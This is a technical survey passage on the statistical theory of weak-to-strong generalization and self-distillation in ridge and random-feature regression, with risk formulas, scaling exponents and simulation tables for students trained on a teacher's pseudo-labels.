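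A teacher that outputs hard labels, which give only the predicted class, does not satisfy the theorem's conditions unless it is always correct. If the target and teacher both take the values −1 and 1, and the teacher has accuracy A, then ‖f_T‖² = 1 and ⟨f_T, f*⟩ = 2A − 1, so the condition ‖f_T‖² ≤ ⟨f_T, f*⟩ holds only if A = 1. A teacher that makes mistakes could reduce its squared error by scaling its outputs toward zero.

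With such a teacher, a student's squared error can also fall below ¾ L_T². A teacher with 90% accuracy has a squared error of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the theorem's lower bound for the student would be 0.126. A student whose only feature is the target learns a coefficient of 0.8 and has a squared error of 0.04. Part of this gain comes from undoing the teacher's overconfidence. If the teacher multiplied its labels by 0.8, it would satisfy the condition with a squared error of 0.36, and the same student's error would be about 0.13, again the square of the teacher's.

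The student's success in Wu and Sahai's model does not depend on hard labels, though, since they note that real-valued scores would change only constants in their results. A teacher that outputs such scores satisfies the teacher's half of the condition in their model, because its scores are so small that scaling them up, not down, would improve their fit to the target.

### Starting from a pretrained predictor

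The theorem applies only to training that starts the student's weights at zero or shrinks them toward zero. Medvedev and colleagues stress that pretrained features alone do not remove the limit, which still holds if the student learns a new output layer from zero on top of them. The limit does not apply if the student starts from a pretrained output layer, or if a penalty pulls its weights toward pretrained values instead of zero. In the extreme case, the pretrained predictor already equals the target, so the student has no error before it is trained on any pseudo-labels.

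The student can also end up better than both its teacher and its starting point. In one example, half of the target's signal lies in a direction of variance 1 and half in a direction of variance 0.01. The teacher has learned only the first half and the pretrained predictor only the second, so each has a risk of 0.5. By training time t = 5, a student that starts from the pretrained predictor has learned 99.3% of the first half and lost 4.9% of the coefficient in the second. Its risk is 0.0012, while any student that started from zero would have a risk of at least 0.19. Ridge regression toward the pretrained weights, with a penalty of 0.1, gives a risk of 0.008.

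This advantage depends on the student having information that the teacher lacks. If both start from the same predictor, the proof works with that predictor in place of zero. If that predictor has risk D, the limit becomes L_S ≥ ¾ L_T²/D, which is stricter than before when D is below one.

Two analyses from May 2026 study students that start from pretrained weights in nonlinear models, where fixed features do not describe the training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a target that depends on a single hidden direction. The student searches for this direction with a weight vector of fixed length, which cannot shrink toward zero. If the student starts from random weights and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the dimension, it makes no progress in the high-dimensional limit, even with true labels.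 Pretraining, which they model as finding the direction of highest variance in unlabeled data, can place the student close enough to the target for training to work.

Yao, Wang and colleagues prove that the student then stays near the target, with an error that depends partly on the teacher's bias. They do not prove that the student's risk is lower than the teacher's. In their simulations, though, students that started with a correlation of at least 0.7 with the hidden direction overtook the teacher, then slowly fell back toward its level as training continued.

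In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) give the student partial knowledge of several tasks. For each task, pretraining has identified a low-dimensional subspace that contains the relevant direction, but not the direction itself. The student trains its first layer on a nonlinear transformation of the teacher's outputs. For a subspace of dimension D, it needs on the order of D^1.5 examples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the full input's dimension.

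Here too, the teacher's errors set a floor on the student's error. The theorem guarantees an alignment with the target direction that is no better than the teacher's, up to logarithmic factors. The student is broader than its specialized teacher because, under suitable conditions, it largely keeps its features for other tasks. Both analyses fall outside the conditions of the squared-error limit, but neither proves a larger improvement than that limit would allow.

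## A student regularized more strongly than its teacher (May 2025)

The lower limit on a student's risk does not cover teachers whose predictions are too large overall, such as one that fits noisy labels with too small a penalty. A student can improve on such a teacher just by shrinking its predictions more. In May 2025, Moniri and Hassani worked out exactly when this happens in ridge regression, and they presented the work at NeurIPS later that year. When all features have the same variance, a ridge student can beat a ridge teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small.

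### Shrinking a single coefficient

Suppose the target's coefficient is 1 in a direction of variance 1. An unpenalized teacher gets this coefficient right on average, with an error variance of 0.1, so its risk is 0.100. By the formula from the first section, the best fraction of the teacher's coefficient for a student to copy is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Shrinking the signal by 9% adds 0.008 to the student's risk, but the error inherited from the teacher falls from 0.100 to 0.083, for a total risk of 0.091. The student beats the teacher whenever it keeps between 82% and 100% of the coefficient.

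Now suppose the teacher has already multiplied its coefficient by 1/1.1. Its risk is 0.091, and a student that copies a fraction s of the new coefficient has a risk of

0.091 + 0.909 (1 − s)².

Any further shrinkage hurts. A student that keeps 90% is back at 0.100, the same as the unpenalized teacher. If the teacher has shrunk its coefficient more than this, further shrinkage by the student does even more harm.

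### The condition on the two penalties

Moniri and Hassani study this trade-off with p uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1. The true coefficients are random, and their squares sum to about one. The teacher trains with a ridge penalty ρ_T on n_T true labels that have noise of variance σ². The student trains with a ridge penalty ρ_S on n_S fresh pseudo-labels. The formulas describe the limit in which n_T, n_S and p grow in proportion.

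Although the features have equal variances in the population, their variances in a finite sample differ by direction. Where the sample variance is d, ridge regression loses a fraction ρ/(d + ρ) of the coefficient. Let A be the average of this lost fraction over the p directions of the sample, and Q the average of its square. If τ is the effective ridge, which solves p/(1 + τ) = n(1 − ρ/τ), then

A = τ/(1 + τ) and Q = τ²/((1 + τ)² − p/n).

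With subscripts for teacher and student, the teacher's risk is approximately

L_T = Q_T + (ρ*/ρ_T)(A_T − Q_T), where ρ* = σ² p/n_T.

The first term is the signal the teacher loses to shrinkage, and the second is the noise it fits. The risk is lowest when ρ_T = ρ*. The best penalty is larger when there is more noise or there are fewer labels per feature.

The student starts from the teacher's weight vector, in effect, and loses part of it. Its inputs are independent of the teacher's, and no direction is special, so on average it loses the same share of the teacher's signal as of the teacher's error. In the notation of the last section, the theorem of Moniri and Hassani then simplifies to

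L_S − L_T = Q_S ‖f_T‖² − 2A_S (‖f_T‖² − ⟨f_T, f*⟩).

The first term is the squared size of what the student loses, which is always a cost. The second can outweigh it only if ‖f_T‖² exceeds ⟨f_T, f*⟩, which means that the teacher's predictions are too large overall. In this model,

‖f_T‖² / ⟨f_T, f*⟩ = 1 + h, with h = (ρ* − ρ_T) / √((1 + p/n_T + ρ_T)² − 4p/n_T).

The number h measures the teacher's excess size, and it was 0.1 in the single-direction example. The student wins exactly when

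Q_S/A_S < 2h/(1 + h).

If the teacher's penalty is ρ* or larger, h is zero or negative and no student penalty satisfies the condition.

In one set of simulations, Moniri and Hassani used 500 features, 2,000 labels in each stage and σ² = 1, so the teacher's best penalty was 0.25. They varied both penalties, and the difference between the two risks, averaged over ten trials, closely matched the formula. The table gives the formula's values for four teachers.

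| Teacher's penalty | Teacher's risk | Student penalties that win | Best student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | Below 0.75 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | Below 0.26 | 0.244 |
| 0.25 | 0.236 | None | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 0.263 | None | 0.263 |

In the last two rows, the best student has no penalty and copies its teacher exactly. In the first two rows, the student makes up for some of the teacher's missing shrinkage, but its risk stays above 0.236, the risk of the well-tuned teacher.

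An unpenalized teacher does worst when it has about as many labels as features, because it then greatly amplifies the label noise. The student's risk also peaks at that point. Moniri and Hassani expect their formulas to hold for many non-Gaussian features, since only the features' means and covariances should matter in the limit, but they leave a full study to future work.

### Fewer pseudo-labels than features

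The students in the table had four pseudo-labels per feature, so without a penalty they would copy the teacher. A small penalty therefore shrinks every coefficient a little, which helps whenever the teacher is under-regularized.

With fewer pseudo-labels than features and no penalty, a student keeps only the projection of the teacher's weight vector onto the span of its inputs. This is an inefficient way to shrink, because for a given average loss A_S, the cost Q_S is lowest when the loss is even across directions. Here each direction's loss is either zero or total, so Q_S/A_S is one. The student then wins only if h exceeds one, which means that the teacher is worse than predicting zero.

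Adding a penalty at first makes the loss more even, since the student now also gives up part of what it would have kept. Too large a penalty makes it lose nearly everything, and the ratio returns to one. The lowest value in between is (1 + δ)/2, with δ = √(1 − n_S/p), so a winning penalty exists only if

h > (1 + δ)/(3 − δ).

With almost as many pseudo-labels as features, h must exceed about one third. With very few, it must be close to one. (This condition follows from the risk formula. The version printed in the paper has the inequality reversed and the wrong sign in front of a square root.)

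The second simulation has 500 features, 2,000 true labels, only 416 pseudo-labels and σ² = 4. The teacher's best penalty is now 1, but a student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33. To beat a teacher with penalty 0.3, the student needs a penalty between 0.05 and 0.78, and even the best choice reduces the risk only from 0.70 to 0.68. If the teacher's penalty is below about 0.1, the teacher does worse than predicting zero, and a student with any penalty beats it.

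### A penalty that differs by direction

An ordinary ridge penalty treats all directions alike. Moniri and Hassani's second mechanism gives the student a penalty that is weaker in one direction, which the student is supposed to have learned in pretraining. The student minimizes

(1/n_S) Σ (pseudo-label − prediction)² + ρ_S ‖Γ⁻¹w‖², with Γ = I + p g gᵀ,

where w is the weight vector and g the learned direction. In a large problem, the penalty along g all but disappears. This is equivalent to stretching the inputs along g and then using an ordinary ridge penalty, so the student effectively has a spectrum with one high-variance direction.

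An example with two directions shows the benefit. Both directions have variance 1, and the true coefficients are 1 in the first and 0 in the second. An unpenalized teacher has an error variance of 0.1 in each direction, so its risk is 0.2. The best common shrinkage multiplies both of its coefficients by 1/1.2 and reduces the risk to 0.167. An ordinary ridge student can't improve on a teacher tuned this way.

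If the student penalizes only the second direction, heavily enough to drop the teacher's coefficient there, it keeps the first coefficient, including the 17% shortfall. Its risk is then 0.028 from the shortfall plus 0.069 from the remaining error, or 0.097 in total. If the student instead leaves the second direction alone and halves the first coefficient, its risk is 0.43. If the learned direction lies midway between the two, it contains no more of the signal than the direction at right angles to it, and penalizing either one gains nothing.

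In high dimensions, the benefit depends on the correlation η between the learned direction and the target's weight vector. Let Δ be the difference L_S − L_T for an ordinary ridge student with the same penalty, and let K = 1 − A_T be the average fraction of the signal that the teacher keeps. The theorem for weighted ridge then reads

L_S − L_T = Δ − η² (K² Q_S + 2K(1 − K) A_S).

The term in parentheses is never negative. Its first part is signal that the ordinary student would have discarded. The second part arises because the teacher has already shrunk this signal, and shrinking a coefficient that is already too small does extra damage. A useless direction, with η = 0, does no harm in the limit because it is one of very many.

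Moniri and Hassani tested the formula against a tuned teacher with 500 features, 2,000 labels in each stage and σ² = 1. The results followed the predicted curves even though they came from single runs instead of averages. By the formula, the best student's risk is 0.225 for η = 0.68, 0.173 for η = 0.89 and 0.089 for η = 0.98, compared with 0.236 for the teacher. Any positive η gives at least a slight gain over a tuned teacher under the formula if the student has more pseudo-labels than features and a small enough penalty, although the paper describes students with small η as never beating the teacher. With 416 pseudo-labels, η has to exceed about 0.84 for the student to do better.

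Some students also beat over-regularized teachers in two further simulations, one with η = 0.8 and 2,000 pseudo-labels and the other with η = 0.88 and 416 pseudo-labels. Ordinary ridge students never do this. But none of these students can undo the teacher's shrinkage along the target. Even with η = 1 and a very large penalty on everything else, the tuned teacher's student has a risk of (1 − K)² = 0.056, which is the square of the teacher's risk. A narrow teacher's student reaches the same value when it drops all the spill.

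The paper's third mechanism is nonlinear. In one gradient step, a pretrained student learns an easy, task-specific direction from its teacher and keeps a harder direction that the teacher could not learn.

### Mixing true labels with a model's own predictions

An over-regularized teacher needs larger coefficients, and training on its predictions alone only makes them smaller. A student that also sees the true labels can correct the teacher in either direction. This goes beyond weak-to-strong training in the strict sense, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, study a student that has the same inputs, features and penalty ρ as its teacher. It minimizes

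(1 − ξ) · (error on the true labels) + ξ · (error on the teacher's predictions) + ρ ‖w‖²,

where both errors are mean squared errors. The mixing weight ξ can be any real number, including one below zero or above one.

Minimizing this loss amounts to ridge regression on the mixed labels (1 − ξ)y + ξŷ, where y is the true label and ŷ the teacher's prediction. Ridge predictions depend linearly on the labels, so the student is also a mixture,

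f = (1 − ξ) f_T + ξ f_P,

where f_P is the student trained on the teacher's predictions alone. At ξ = 0 the student equals its teacher, so the best ξ can't make it worse.

In a direction with sample variance d, the teacher keeps a fraction d/(d + ρ) of the labels' component, and f_P keeps the square of that fraction. The difference is ρd/(d + ρ)², which is ρ times the rate at which the teacher's fraction falls as its penalty ρ grows. To first order, moving from the teacher toward f_P (positive ξ) therefore has the same effect as raising the teacher's penalty, and moving away from f_P (negative ξ) has the same effect as lowering it.

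The risk is a parabola in ξ, and Dang and colleagues find its minimum at

ξ* = −(ρ/2) · R′(ρ)/D,

where R′(ρ) is the slope of the teacher's risk as a function of its penalty, and D is the mean squared difference between f_T and f_P. If the risk falls as the penalty grows, the teacher is under-regularized and the best weight is positive. If the risk rises, the teacher is over-regularized and the best weight is negative. The best mixture reduces the teacher's risk by (ρ²/4) · R′(ρ)²/D, so it is strictly better at every penalty where the slope is not zero. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data arise, and it also covers test inputs from a different distribution.

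The single-direction example shows how a negative weight works. Suppose the teacher has a penalty of 1 and the sample variance is 1. The teacher then keeps only half of the coefficient, when it should keep 91%, and a student trained on its predictions would keep a quarter. With a weight of ξ = −1.64, the mixture keeps 0.5 + 1.64 × 0.25 = 0.91. The mixed label is 2.64 times the true label minus 1.64 times the teacher's prediction, which exaggerates the part the teacher failed to fit. The student's penalty shrinks this exaggerated label to the right size. For an under-regularized teacher with a penalty of 0.05, the best weight would be 0.95.

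Computing ξ* exactly requires knowing the true risk, so Dang and colleagues estimate it from the training data. They use generalized cross-validation, which corrects the residuals of f_T and f_P for the flexibility of each fit, and insert the results into the formula for ξ*. This requires no held-out labels or further fits, and the estimate converges to the best weight as the sample size and the number of features grow in proportion.

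### The same inputs or fresh ones

In ridge regression with equal variances, inputs the teacher has already seen help a student more than fresh inputs do, though one would expect the opposite. The next table lists what the limiting formulas give in the earlier setting with 500 features, 2,000 true labels and σ² = 1, assuming a teacher with almost no penalty.

| Predictor | Risk |
|---|---|
| Teacher with almost no penalty | 0.333 |
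| Best ridge student, 2,000 fresh pseudo-labels | 0.263 |
| Best ridge student, unlimited fresh pseudo-labels | 0.250 |
| Best mixture of true labels and predictions on the teacher's own inputs | 0.238 |
| Teacher with its best penalty | 0.236 |

The teacher's noise is largest in the directions that happened to vary little in its sample, because the labels give little information about the coefficients there. A student that reuses the same inputs shrinks these directions the most. Fresh inputs vary little in other directions, which are unrelated to the teacher's noise. With unlimited fresh inputs, all directions vary equally, so the student can only shrink them all by the same factor.

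Dang and colleagues prove a version of this for equal variances, a randomly oriented target and as many fresh inputs as original ones. At every penalty, the best mixture on the original inputs has a risk at least as low as the best mixture of the teacher and a student trained on the teacher's predictions for fresh inputs. The case of unequal variances remains open. Their formula for ξ* also fails for fresh inputs, because f_P no longer lies along the path that the teacher would follow as its penalty changes.

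### Would a better teacher make the student unnecessary?

In both tables, the simplest way to get the lowest risk is to give the teacher the right penalty. One can reasonably object that the student in this model only corrects an avoidable mistake in the teacher's penalty. The same objection applies to the improvement in scaling exponents that Wu and colleagues found, since a student can't improve on the exponent of a teacher already tuned to the minimax rate.

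The objection is correct when the population variances are equal. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) proves that, in this case, ridge regression with the best penalty has the lowest limiting risk among all methods that rescale the fitted coefficients by a continuous function of the sample variances. This class also includes early stopping.

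With unequal variances, a single ridge penalty is no longer the best choice. Lecoiu and colleagues analyze a spectrum in which s directions have distinct higher variances and all the others share one lower variance. If the target has a component in each of the s directions and in the rest, self-distillation can reach the lowest risk in the class in s rounds, but no fewer. Each round mixes the true labels with the previous round's predictions and has its own penalty. Of the s + 1 penalties, s are negative, so those rounds amplify some coefficients instead of shrinking them. The result has strictly lower risk than any ridge penalty, any fixed number of gradient steps and any self-distillation that uses the same penalty in every round.

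Dang and colleagues compared the best self-distilled model at any penalty with the best ordinary ridge model on real data. Self-distillation had lower risk on a blog-comment dataset and an air-quality dataset, but it had no advantage on a crime-rate dataset or on image features from a pretrained network. At the best ridge penalty, the slope is zero and mixing gains nothing, so any advantage has to come from combining a different penalty with the right weight.

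Even these gains do not strictly require a student. After any number of rounds, the self-distilled model is a fixed filter applied to the original labels, and anyone with the data could apply that filter directly. The case for a student is slightly stronger with weighted ridge, because the student has information about the target that no tuning of the teacher's single penalty could supply. But if true labels were available, the student could learn from them and avoid the teacher's shrinkage.

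The objection does not apply when nobody can retrain the teacher. The teacher's owner may have deleted the training data or be unable to share it because of privacy, safety or storage constraints. If the teacher represents human supervisors, there is no ridge penalty to adjust. In these cases a student can still add the shrinkage the teacher lacked, provided that someone knows whether the teacher was regularized too weakly.

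In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) study the case where one can only query the teacher. They train a ridge student on the teacher's predictions for fresh inputs, then predict with the mixture (1 − ξ) f_T + ξ f_S. For almost every pair of teacher and student penalties, the best mixture is strictly better than the teacher, even if the fresh inputs come from a different distribution. If the teacher is over-regularized, the mixture can still improve on it with a negative ξ.

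The best weight depends on whether the teacher has shrunk too much or too little, which can't be determined from the teacher's predictions and the unlabeled inputs alone. Dang and colleagues show that a small set of true labels is enough, because the best weight is a single number, the slope in a regression of the teacher's errors on the difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions.

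More unlabeled inputs do not always help this mixture. When all variances are equal and the inputs are unlimited, the student is a scaled-down copy of its teacher, so mixing the two can rescale the teacher by any factor. But a student with hardly any pseudo-labels predicts almost zero, and mixing it in rescales the teacher just as well. With an intermediate number of pseudo-labels, the student loses some directions and keeps others, so the mixture corrects the teacher unevenly. The benefit is smallest for a lightly penalized student with about as many pseudo-labels as features.

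## When the student's error falls faster than the teacher's (March 2026)

In the ridge regressions of the previous section, labels and features grow in proportion, so a student's advantage over its teacher settles at a fixed size. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues asked whether the student's risk can fall with a larger exponent than the teacher's, so that the advantage keeps growing with the data. Their formulas give the conditions for this. In the most extreme case, the teacher's risk never falls, while the student's falls at the minimax rate. They presented the work at ICML later that year.

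Both models are random-feature networks with a ridge penalty. The teacher has m_T features and a penalty ρ_T, and it fits n_T true labels with noise of variance σ². It then labels n_S fresh inputs. The student fits these pseudo-labels with m_S random features of its own and a penalty ρ_S. (As before, ρ is a penalty on the averaged loss.)

### Two effective ridges for each model

The earlier formulas handle limited data and limited width separately, with one effective ridge for each. A model with both limits needs two effective ridges at once. For n labels, m features and a penalty ρ, they are the numbers θ and τ that satisfy

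Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + τ) = n (1 − ρ/θ) = m (1 − θ/τ).

The limited sample raises the penalty from ρ to θ, and the limited width raises it further to τ. With unlimited width, θ and τ are equal. With unlimited labels and no penalty, θ is zero and the sum equals m, the equation Oliveira and Paquette solve for a narrow teacher.

The sum on the left roughly counts the directions with variance above τ, which are the ones the model can learn. This count is the model's effective capacity, written K_T for the teacher and K_S for the student. It can't exceed the number of labels or the number of features, and a larger penalty lowers it.

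*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) had already expressed the risk of a single model in terms of θ and τ. Wu and colleagues extend the formula to a second model that trains on the first one's predictions. The extended formula contains each model's pair of effective ridges, the spectrum, the target and the noise level, but no random quantities.

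### What the student inherits

Label noise reaches the student only through the teacher, so Wu and colleagues split the student's risk into inherited variance, which is proportional to σ², and inherited bias, which is the risk that would remain if the true labels were noiseless. This split differs slightly from the one in the first section because it counts error from the random draw of the features as bias.

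The variance has a short formula when both models have very many features. Let k_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ_T) be the fraction of the labels' component that the teacher keeps in direction i, and s_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ_S) the fraction of the teacher's coefficient that the student keeps. With Ω_T = Σ_i k_i²/n_T and Ω_S = Σ_i s_i²/n_S, the inherited variance is

σ² / (n_T (1 − Ω_T)) · Σ_i k_i² [ s_i² + (1 − s_i)² Ω_S/(1 − Ω_S) ].

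The factor in front of the sum, times k_i², is the noise the teacher picked up in direction i. The student copies a fraction s_i of it. The second term in the brackets is the leakage from the part the student does not copy. This leakage is small when the student's capacity is far below its number of pseudo-labels.

The inherited bias has the same structure. On average, the student keeps a fraction s_i k_i of the target's ith coefficient, and the signal that each model misses leaks into its other directions. For very wide networks, the full formula is the two-stage formula of Ildiz and colleagues with ridge penalties added and the fresh noise on the pseudo-labels removed.

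### An additive guarantee

Defilippis and colleagues give a multiplicative guarantee for a single model. For typical spectra and penalties that are not too small, the actual risk differs from the formula's value by at most a small percentage that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2). If the formula gives a risk of one in a million, the actual risk is also close to one in a million, so the guarantee can confirm a scaling exponent.

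Wu and colleagues' guarantee for the student is only additive. At best, it puts the actual risk within about n^(−1/2) of the formula, where n is now the smallest of the four sample sizes and widths. If the formula predicts that the student's risk falls as n_T^(−2/3), the allowed error eventually exceeds the predicted risk, and the theorem can't rule out that the actual risk falls only as n_T^(−1/2).

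The student's risk is harder to control because it expands into several terms that do not shrink with the sample size and nearly cancel, so small errors in each term are large compared with what remains. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a multiplicative bound holds for many spectra and targets, but say it is technically challenging to prove. Oliveira and Paquette, whose two-stage formulas also lack a proof, consider the missing steps mathematical technicalities that would reveal nothing new about the learning problem.

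The additive bound is still enough when the risk falls slowly. Wu and colleagues point to spectra with a near 1 and targets with r near 0. In these cases, the theorem covers some students with a better exponent than their teacher's, including some whose teacher's risk does not fall at all.

Both guarantees also assume that sums of squared features stay close to their averages. Independent Gaussian features satisfy this, but many nonlinear ones do not. Defilippis and colleagues expect a more involved proof to cover inputs and weights spread evenly over a sphere.

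### Source and capacity conditions

To get exponents from the formulas, Wu and colleagues use the two power laws from the first section:

λ_i = i^(−a) and λ_i β_i² = i^(−(1+2ar)), with a > 1 and r > 0.

The first is the capacity condition and the second is the source condition. For a = 2 and r = 1/2, the signal in successive directions is 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on. The first direction contains 83% of the signal, and all directions after the hundredth together contain about 0.004%. In general, the signal beyond direction K totals about K^(−2ar), so a model that learns only K directions misses at least this much.

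The squared coefficients β_i² have a finite sum exactly when r > 1/2, and an infinitely wide network can then represent the target with weights of finite size. For smaller r, the network can only approximate the target, and better approximations require ever larger weights.

Under the capacity condition, about ρ^(−1/a) directions have variance above ρ. Up to constant factors, the capacities are therefore

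K_T = min(ρ_T^(−1/a), n_T, m_T) and K_S = min(ρ_S^(−1/a), n_S, m_S).

The teacher's capacity, K_T, is the smallest of three limits, which depend on the labels, the features and the penalty. Suppose a teacher has a million labels, 10,000 features and a penalty of 0.000001, and a = 2. The penalty limits the teacher to about 1,000 directions, fewer than the labels or features would allow, so K_T is about 1,000. Changing the number of features slightly would not affect it.

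Wu and colleagues let widths, penalties and n_S vary as powers of n_T. The capacities are then also powers of n_T, K_T = n_T^(z_T) and K_S = n_T^(z_S), with z_T ≤ 1. The teacher in the example has z_T = 1/2.

### The teacher's exponents

The teacher's variance is of order σ² K_T/n_T, because each direction it learns adds a noise error of about σ²/n_T. Its exponent is 1 − z_T. The teacher's bias is of order

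K_T^(−2a·min(r,1)) + K_T^(1−2a·min(r,1/2)) / m_T.

The first term is signal that the teacher fails to learn. Smoother targets improve it only up to r = 1. Beyond that point, most of the loss comes from the small fraction that ridge regression removes from even the strongest coefficients. Ildiz and colleagues' exponent also stops improving at r = 1.

The second term is the spill of a narrow network. For r above 1/2, it equals the total variance of the features beyond direction K_T, divided by the width.

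More capacity lowers the bias but raises the variance. If the network is wide enough, the best compromise is z_T = 1/(1 + 2a·min(r,1)), and the teacher's risk then falls as

n_T^(−2a·min(r,1)/(1+2a·min(r,1))).

For r up to 1, this is the minimax rate. Defilippis and colleagues also determined how wide the network must be to reach it. For a = 2 and r = 1/2, it needs on the order of n_T^(1/3) features, while the best earlier bound required n_T^(2/3). For a million labels, that is about 100 features instead of 10,000, up to constant factors.

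### Why the student needs the smaller capacity

If z_S is at least z_T, the student can learn every direction that the teacher learned. Its variance is then of the same order as the teacher's and its bias is at least of the same order, so its exponent can't be better. A better exponent therefore requires z_T > z_S, which means the supposedly stronger model must have less capacity than its teacher. The student can still be much wider than the teacher, or even infinitely wide, as long as its penalty limits its capacity enough.

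When z_T > z_S, the formulas of Wu and colleagues imply that, up to constants,

(student's variance) / (teacher's variance) = K_S/K_T + K_S/n_S.

The first ratio is the share of the teacher's noisy directions that the student copies. The second is leakage from the directions it leaves out. The exponent improves only if both ratios shrink as n_T grows, so the student's capacity must be far below both the teacher's capacity and the number of pseudo-labels.

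The student's own smaller capacity adds a bias of order

K_S^(−2a·min(r,1)) + K_S^(1−2a·min(r,1/2)) / m_S,

just as it would with true labels. It also inherits the teacher's spill, multiplied by

(K_S/K_T)^(a+1) + K_S/n_S + K_S/n_T.

Whether the student comes out ahead depends on which error dominates its teacher's risk.

### A well-tuned teacher

No student can improve on the exponent of an optimally tuned teacher. For r up to 1, such a teacher already reaches the minimax rate, which also limits the student.

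For r above 1, the teacher's error falls more slowly than the minimax rate, so a student could in principle improve on it. With a = 2 and r = 2, for example, the best ridge exponent is 4/5 and the minimax exponent is 8/9. But a ridge student can't make this improvement, because the teacher already shrinks the strong coefficients too much and a second ridge regression shrinks them further.

### A teacher that fits too much noise

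If variance dominates the teacher's risk, there is always a student with a better exponent. In this case, the teacher has too much capacity for its number of labels, usually because its penalty is too small, and a student with less capacity filters out much of the noise.

The student's penalty doesn't have to be exactly right. For example, with a = 2, r = 1/2, very wide networks and z_T = 0.6, the teacher's risk falls as n_T^(−0.4). If the student has as many pseudo-labels as the teacher had true labels, any penalty between n_T^(−0.4) and n_T^(−1.2) gives the student a better exponent. A larger penalty removes too much signal, and a smaller one lets through as much noise as the teacher has. The best choice is n_T^(−2/3), which gives the minimax exponent of 2/3.

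The worst overfitting occurs at z_T = 1, when a very wide teacher has almost no penalty. Its variance is then of order σ² K_T/n_T = σ² and does not shrink with more labels, because the teacher fits the noise in each new label too. With a = 2, the formula gives a teacher risk close to σ².

Suppose this teacher's student has n_S = n_T pseudo-labels and a penalty of n_T^(1/3) on the summed loss, so ρ_S = n_T^(−2/3). The student's capacity is then of order n_T^(1/3), so z_S = 1/3. Its bias falls as n_T^(−2z_S) and its variance as n_T^(−(1−z_S)), both of which equal n_T^(−2/3). As n_T grows from a thousand to a million, the student's risk therefore falls by a factor of 100 while the teacher's stays flat.

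The full formula gives actual values as well as exponents. The table assumes σ² = 1, and predicting zero everywhere would have a risk of 1.2.

| True labels | Teacher with almost no penalty | Its student | Same student trained on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.0060 | 0.0027 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.0013 | 0.00059 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.00028 | 0.00013 |

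The student's capacity in the first row is only about 15 directions, compared with 1,000 for its teacher. In the last row, it is about 157, compared with a million.

The last column also gives the risk of a teacher trained with the student's penalty. Retraining the teacher with a properly set penalty yields less than half the student's risk, with the same exponent. Training the student on an overfitted teacher's labels instead raises the risk by a constant factor, partly because the teacher's fit amplifies the noise and partly because of leakage in the second stage.

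The additive guarantee is too loose to confirm the student's predicted risk of 0.00028 in the last row. With a million labels, n_T^(−1/2) is 0.001, more than three times that risk even before any constants.

### How the number of pseudo-labels matters

The teacher in this example spreads its noise over about n_T directions, and the student uses almost none of them. Most of the teacher's error therefore acts like fresh random noise with variance about σ² in the student's training. This noise averages out, so even if the student has fewer pseudo-labels than the teacher had true labels, its error can still fall at the rate n_S^(−2/3), as it would with noisy true labels.

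Adding pseudo-labels beyond n_S = n_T helps the student little. The student also copies some noise in the directions it learns, about σ² K_S/n_T in total, and more pseudo-labels do not average this noise out. With 1,000 true labels and the same ρ_S, unlimited pseudo-labels lower the student's risk only from 0.027 to 0.020.

In this example, the best ρ_S is of order n_S^(−2/3) when there are fewer than n_T pseudo-labels, and stays at order n_T^(−2/3) when there are more. A fixed penalty on the summed loss therefore becomes too weak as pseudo-labels are added. For 1,000 true labels, the penalty in the example is 10. Keeping that penalty with ten million pseudo-labels would lower ρ_S from 0.01 to 0.000001. The student would then copy most of the noise its teacher had learned, and its risk would rise to about 0.76.

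Using few pseudo-labels can't replace the penalty. In their discussion of very wide networks, Wu and colleagues say that a student with a tiny penalty can also improve the exponent if it has suitably few pseudo-labels, but this conflicts with their theorem. Such a student's capacity equals its number of pseudo-labels, so the leakage ratio K_S/n_S is about one and the student's variance is of the same order as the teacher's.

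With 1,000 true labels and 100 pseudo-labels, the formula gives a risk of about 0.84 for a student with almost no penalty, slightly below its teacher's 1.0. Raising the penalty to 0.046 reduces the student's risk to 0.062.

### A teacher that is too narrow

If bias dominates the teacher's risk, the student can achieve a better exponent only in some cases. It can't when most of the bias is signal that the teacher failed to learn, because the student has even less capacity and misses more of that signal. This happens, for example, when the teacher has very many features and is over-regularized.

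But the student can reduce the teacher's spill, because most of it lies in weak directions. Spill can dominate the teacher's bias only if r is above 1/2. Otherwise the unlearned signal is always at least as large as the spill, because a model's capacity can't exceed its width. The student also has to be wider than its teacher. Because the student has less capacity, more of the spectrum lies beyond the directions it learns, so at the same width it would add more spill than it removes.

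Suppose a = 2 and r = 1, and the teacher has n_T^0.3 features (about 63 for a million noisy labels) and almost no penalty. Its unlearned signal falls as n_T^(−1.2), its variance as n_T^(−0.7) and its spill as n_T^(−0.6), so the spill dominates the teacher's risk. A very wide student with n_S = n_T pseudo-labels and ρ_S = n_T^(−0.4) has a capacity of about n_T^0.2, or 16 directions for a million labels. Its risk falls as n_T^(−0.8), which is the minimax rate. As the number of labels grows from a thousand to a million, the teacher's risk falls by a factor of about 63 and the student's by about 250.

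This gain does not require label noise. With clean labels, the teacher's exponent is still 0.6, and the best penalty gives the student an exponent of about 0.86. The mechanism is the same as for the early-stopped students that Medvedev and colleagues studied, but the student's exponent is well below the 1.2 it would have if its risk scaled as the square of the teacher's. A power-law spectrum has no gap between the directions with signal and those with spill, so the student can't remove the spill without also losing signal.

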